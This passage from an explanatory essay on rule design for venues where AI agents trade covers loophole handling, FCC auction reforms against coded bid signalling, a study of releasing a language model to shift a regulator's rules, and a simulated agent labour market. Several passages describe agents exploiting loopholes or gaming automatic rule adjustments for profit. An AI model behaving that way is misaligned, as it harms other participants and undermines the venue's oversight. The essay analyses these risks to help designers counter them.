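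**Letting the result stand** is fairest to an operator that followed the rules as written. The operator may have spent months developing the strategy, and its competitors could have read the same rules. Participants also need to know that the venue will not take back profits because it dislikes how someone earned them. But the people who lost money followed the rules too, and every operator learns that it can keep the profits from the first use of a loophole.

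**Cancelling** gives the losers their money back and leaves the operator no worse off than before. It works for a payment from the venue itself, such as the apple exchange's £480 a day for offers at £900, but works badly for trades that the other side has already relied on.

**A penalty** discourages operators from looking for the next loophole, but just making them return the profits does not. A penalty is fair only if the operator could have known that the conduct was forbidden. The FCC weakened its case when its staff stayed neutral after High Plains complained. If the staff had told all the bidders that week that coded digits broke the rule, the FCC would have had a much stronger case for fining anyone who used them afterwards.

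**Changing only the rule** stops the harm without anyone having to decide who was to blame, but it can change the value of contracts that are already open. If the apple exchange switches on Thursday from settling at the last trade price to settling at an average price, the contracts that settle on Friday will change in value and some of their holders will lose money. The new rule should therefore normally apply only to contracts listed after the change.

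The exchange can settle most of this before it opens:

> An operator keeps profits from conduct that broke no rule, even if nobody foresaw the conduct. If an agent breaks a general standard in a way no ruling has covered, its operator returns the profits but pays no fine. Once the exchange has published a ruling, it may fine anyone who repeats the conduct. The exchange issues at least a temporary ruling within two trading days of a complaint. Any operator may ask in confidence whether a strategy is allowed, and the exchange publishes the answer without the operator's name.

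The second rule would make operators somewhat cautious about anything close to manipulation. The fifth reduces that caution if the exchange answers promptly. An operator with a valuable and harmless idea may still be reluctant to ask, because the published answer would reveal the idea to its competitors. The exchange could delay publishing its answer when it finds the strategy harmless.

### How the FCC changed its auctions

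The FCC's main reform was click-box bidding, which has bidders choose from a short menu of amounts instead of typing a number, so they can't encode messages in the digits. The FCC also limited how often bidders could withdraw bids, and in 2008 it hid their names until the auction ended. *Auction Design and Tacit Collusion in FCC Spectrum Auctions* (Bajari and Yeo, 2008) compared four large auctions.

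| Auction began | How bidders chose amounts | Names during the auction | Bids above the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | Typed any amount | Published | 48.7% |
| 2000 | Menu of nine | Published | 1.1% |
| 2006 | Menu of nine | Published | 1.5% |
| 2008 | Menu of at most three | Hidden | 0.03% |

Bidders can use bids above the minimum to intimidate rivals or send messages, so the fall in such bids is encouraging. Part of the fall occurred because a menu leaves fewer amounts to choose from. The bidders and licences also differed, which may explain some of it.

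A menu cannot prevent a bidder from retaliating with an ordinary bid. In the 1996 auction, NorthCoast retaliated five times without using any code. Hiding names should make this much harder, because a bidder no longer knows whom to punish. Bajari and Yeo looked for retaliation in the last two auctions and, under their strictest definition, found 38 bouts in 2006 and 17 in 2008. The later auction had more than twice as many bids, so the number of bouts per bid fell by about 80%.

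Under the loosest definition, the numbers were 317 and 275. Most of the 275 bouts in the 2008 auction, which hid bidders' names, must have been coincidences unless bidders could guess each other's identities. An auction with hidden names therefore gives a rough measure of how many false alarms a test for retaliation produces.

MetroPCS opposed secrecy, arguing that small firms use the names of other bidders to reassure their lenders. RCR Wireless quoted an objection to the "real costs in pursuit of phantom benefits". The FCC has nevertheless kept secrecy in place. Its 2026 auction applies the standard rules on limited information and collusion, according to the law firm Phillips Lytle (2026).

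### Rule changes that participants can exploit

A participant who can predict how a venue will change its rules may be able to trigger the change. In the 1996 auction, the FCC required bidders to stay active, and it lowered the minimum increase on a licence when bidding there slowed. RCR Wireless' *Agency Tries to Speed Up Bidding in PCS Auction* reports that bidders could exploit this by "parking" in areas they did not want, then moving to the ones they wanted once the increase had dropped. In round 127, the FCC switched to a flat increase of about 10%.

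The FCC's 2006 decision on whether to publish bidders' names was open to similar manipulation. The FCC had announced that it would publish them if bidders' deposits entitled them to bid for at least three times the spectrum on sale, since collusion is harder when competition is strong. The ratio was 3.04. Because the deposits were refundable, a bidder who wanted the names published could have raised the ratio to the threshold by depositing more than it needed. Nothing suggests that anybody did, but an agent that had read the announcement could easily work this out.

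*The Poisoned Apple Effect* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) shows that a participant can also change the rules in its favour by releasing a technology it will not use. Two players, Alice and Bob, each choose a language model to bargain for them over how to divide a sum. A regulator first sets the market's rules, such as whether the models may exchange messages and how many rounds they have. It picks the rules that give the fairest result once both players have chosen their best model. Alice then releases a new model, E, which Bob can use too.

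| Situation | Alice | Bob | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before E: Market 4 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| After E, if the regulator stays with Market 4 | – | – | 0.976 |
| After E, if the regulator moves to Market 8 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.990 |

If the regulator kept Market 4, Alice would use E and fairness would fall to 0.976. Market 8 now scores better, so the regulator switches to it. In Market 8 neither player wants to use E, but Alice has gained 0.03 and Bob has lost 0.04.

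Shapira and colleagues built more than 50,000 games of this kind from the recorded play of 13 language models. In about a third of the cases where a new model helped one player and hurt the other, neither player used it. This fraction doesn't show how often firms would release models for this purpose, because the researchers added each model to the game themselves and Alice did not have to pay to develop it. Their regulator also predicts everyone's response exactly and changes the whole market for a gain of 0.014.

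They conclude that market rules must adapt to new technology, because a regulator that never responded ended up with a worse result in about 40% of cases. In the example, however, Alice exploits the regulator's response. A venue that controls entry could instead keep Market 4 and refuse to admit E, which would give Bob his 0.50 back. But refusing every new model would mean losing benefits, since new technology often improved the result when the regulator's aim was total welfare.

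### What single changes did in Diagon

A rule change can have effects that the designer did not want, even when nobody is trying to exploit it. *Diagon* (Liu, Shang and Jin, 2026) measures such effects in a simulated labour market. The market has 25 agents from five model families, and each agent both hires others and works for them. An agent posts a task such as analysing data, others submit sealed bids, and the winner does the work. The employer must pay half the agreed price and decides after inspecting the work whether to pay the rest. Every six rounds, the market removes the poorest agent and copies the richest.

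Under these rules, agents created 1.58 times as much value per completed task by trading as by doing their own work. But employers underpaid for 14% of the objectively adequate work. Liu and colleagues then changed one thing at a time and ran each version ten times, for 24 rounds each time.

Telling agents which model family they were dealing with had the largest effect. Agents began to trade mostly within their own family, and neither the quality of work nor the agents' wealth improved. Replacing agents six times as fast, which was meant to increase competition, severely reduced both quality and wealth. Telling agents to be honest or collaborative did not reliably reduce payment disputes.

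The results come from one set of fairly small models, so another market might respond differently. Still, they suggest that a venue should record which model each account uses without showing this to other traders. A venue can test for such side effects by first changing a rule in only some of its markets and comparing them with the rest. It should choose those markets at random and keep measuring until the agents have adapted.

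### How often to change the rules

Fixed rules are easy to understand, and operators can invest in strategies that depend on them. They also give agents unlimited time to find a loophole and copy it. Suppose a new loophole appears with every set of rules, agents find it after *d* days, and the daily loss then grows by *s* pounds each day as more operators copy it. If each revision closes the current loophole and costs *C* to write, test and introduce, revising every *T* days costs on average

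$$\frac{C + \tfrac{s}{2}(T-d)^2}{T}$$

pounds a day, which is lowest when

$$T = \sqrt{\frac{2C}{s} + d^2}$$

With *C* = £15,000, *s* = £20 and *d* = 10 days, the best interval between revisions is 40 days, at a cost of £600 a day. Revising every 20 or 80 days costs £800 a day, and revising once a year costs about £3,500 a day. Faster discovery has little effect here, since cutting *d* to five days shortens the best interval by only one day. Faster copying matters more, since raising *s* to £80 shortens the best interval to about 22 days.

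The model overstates the benefit of changing the rules, because it assumes that every change closes the old loophole. Agents that have learned general methods, as EURISKO had, may also find each new loophole faster than the last.

Adjusting the rules continuously avoids waiting for the next revision, but agents can learn to influence the adjustments. Suppose the apple exchange pays 1p a minute per offer when the gap between the best bid and the best offer is above £1, and 0.5p when it is smaller. An operator with 100 offers in the book earns £480 a day at the higher rate and £240 at the lower one, so it has a reason to keep the gap at £1.01. The FCC's falling bid increments had the same weakness. Automatic adjustment is safer when it depends on something no participant can influence, such as the season.

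For most rules, scheduled revisions are the best compromise, but the exchange should also have an emergency power for loopholes that spread too fast to leave until the next revision. This power should let the exchange pause a payment or lower a limit, but not change past results. Each emergency measure should expire at the next scheduled revision unless the exchange adopts it permanently.

Publishing a draft in advance gives honest operators time to adapt, but it also gives others time to search for loopholes. The exchange can benefit from that search by opening a test market under the draft rules and paying the first operator to report each loophole. An operator that expects to earn £500 a day for 40 days from a loophole would want close to £20,000 to report it. If it suspects that several competitors have found the same loophole, it may report it for much less, because only the first report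 earns anything.
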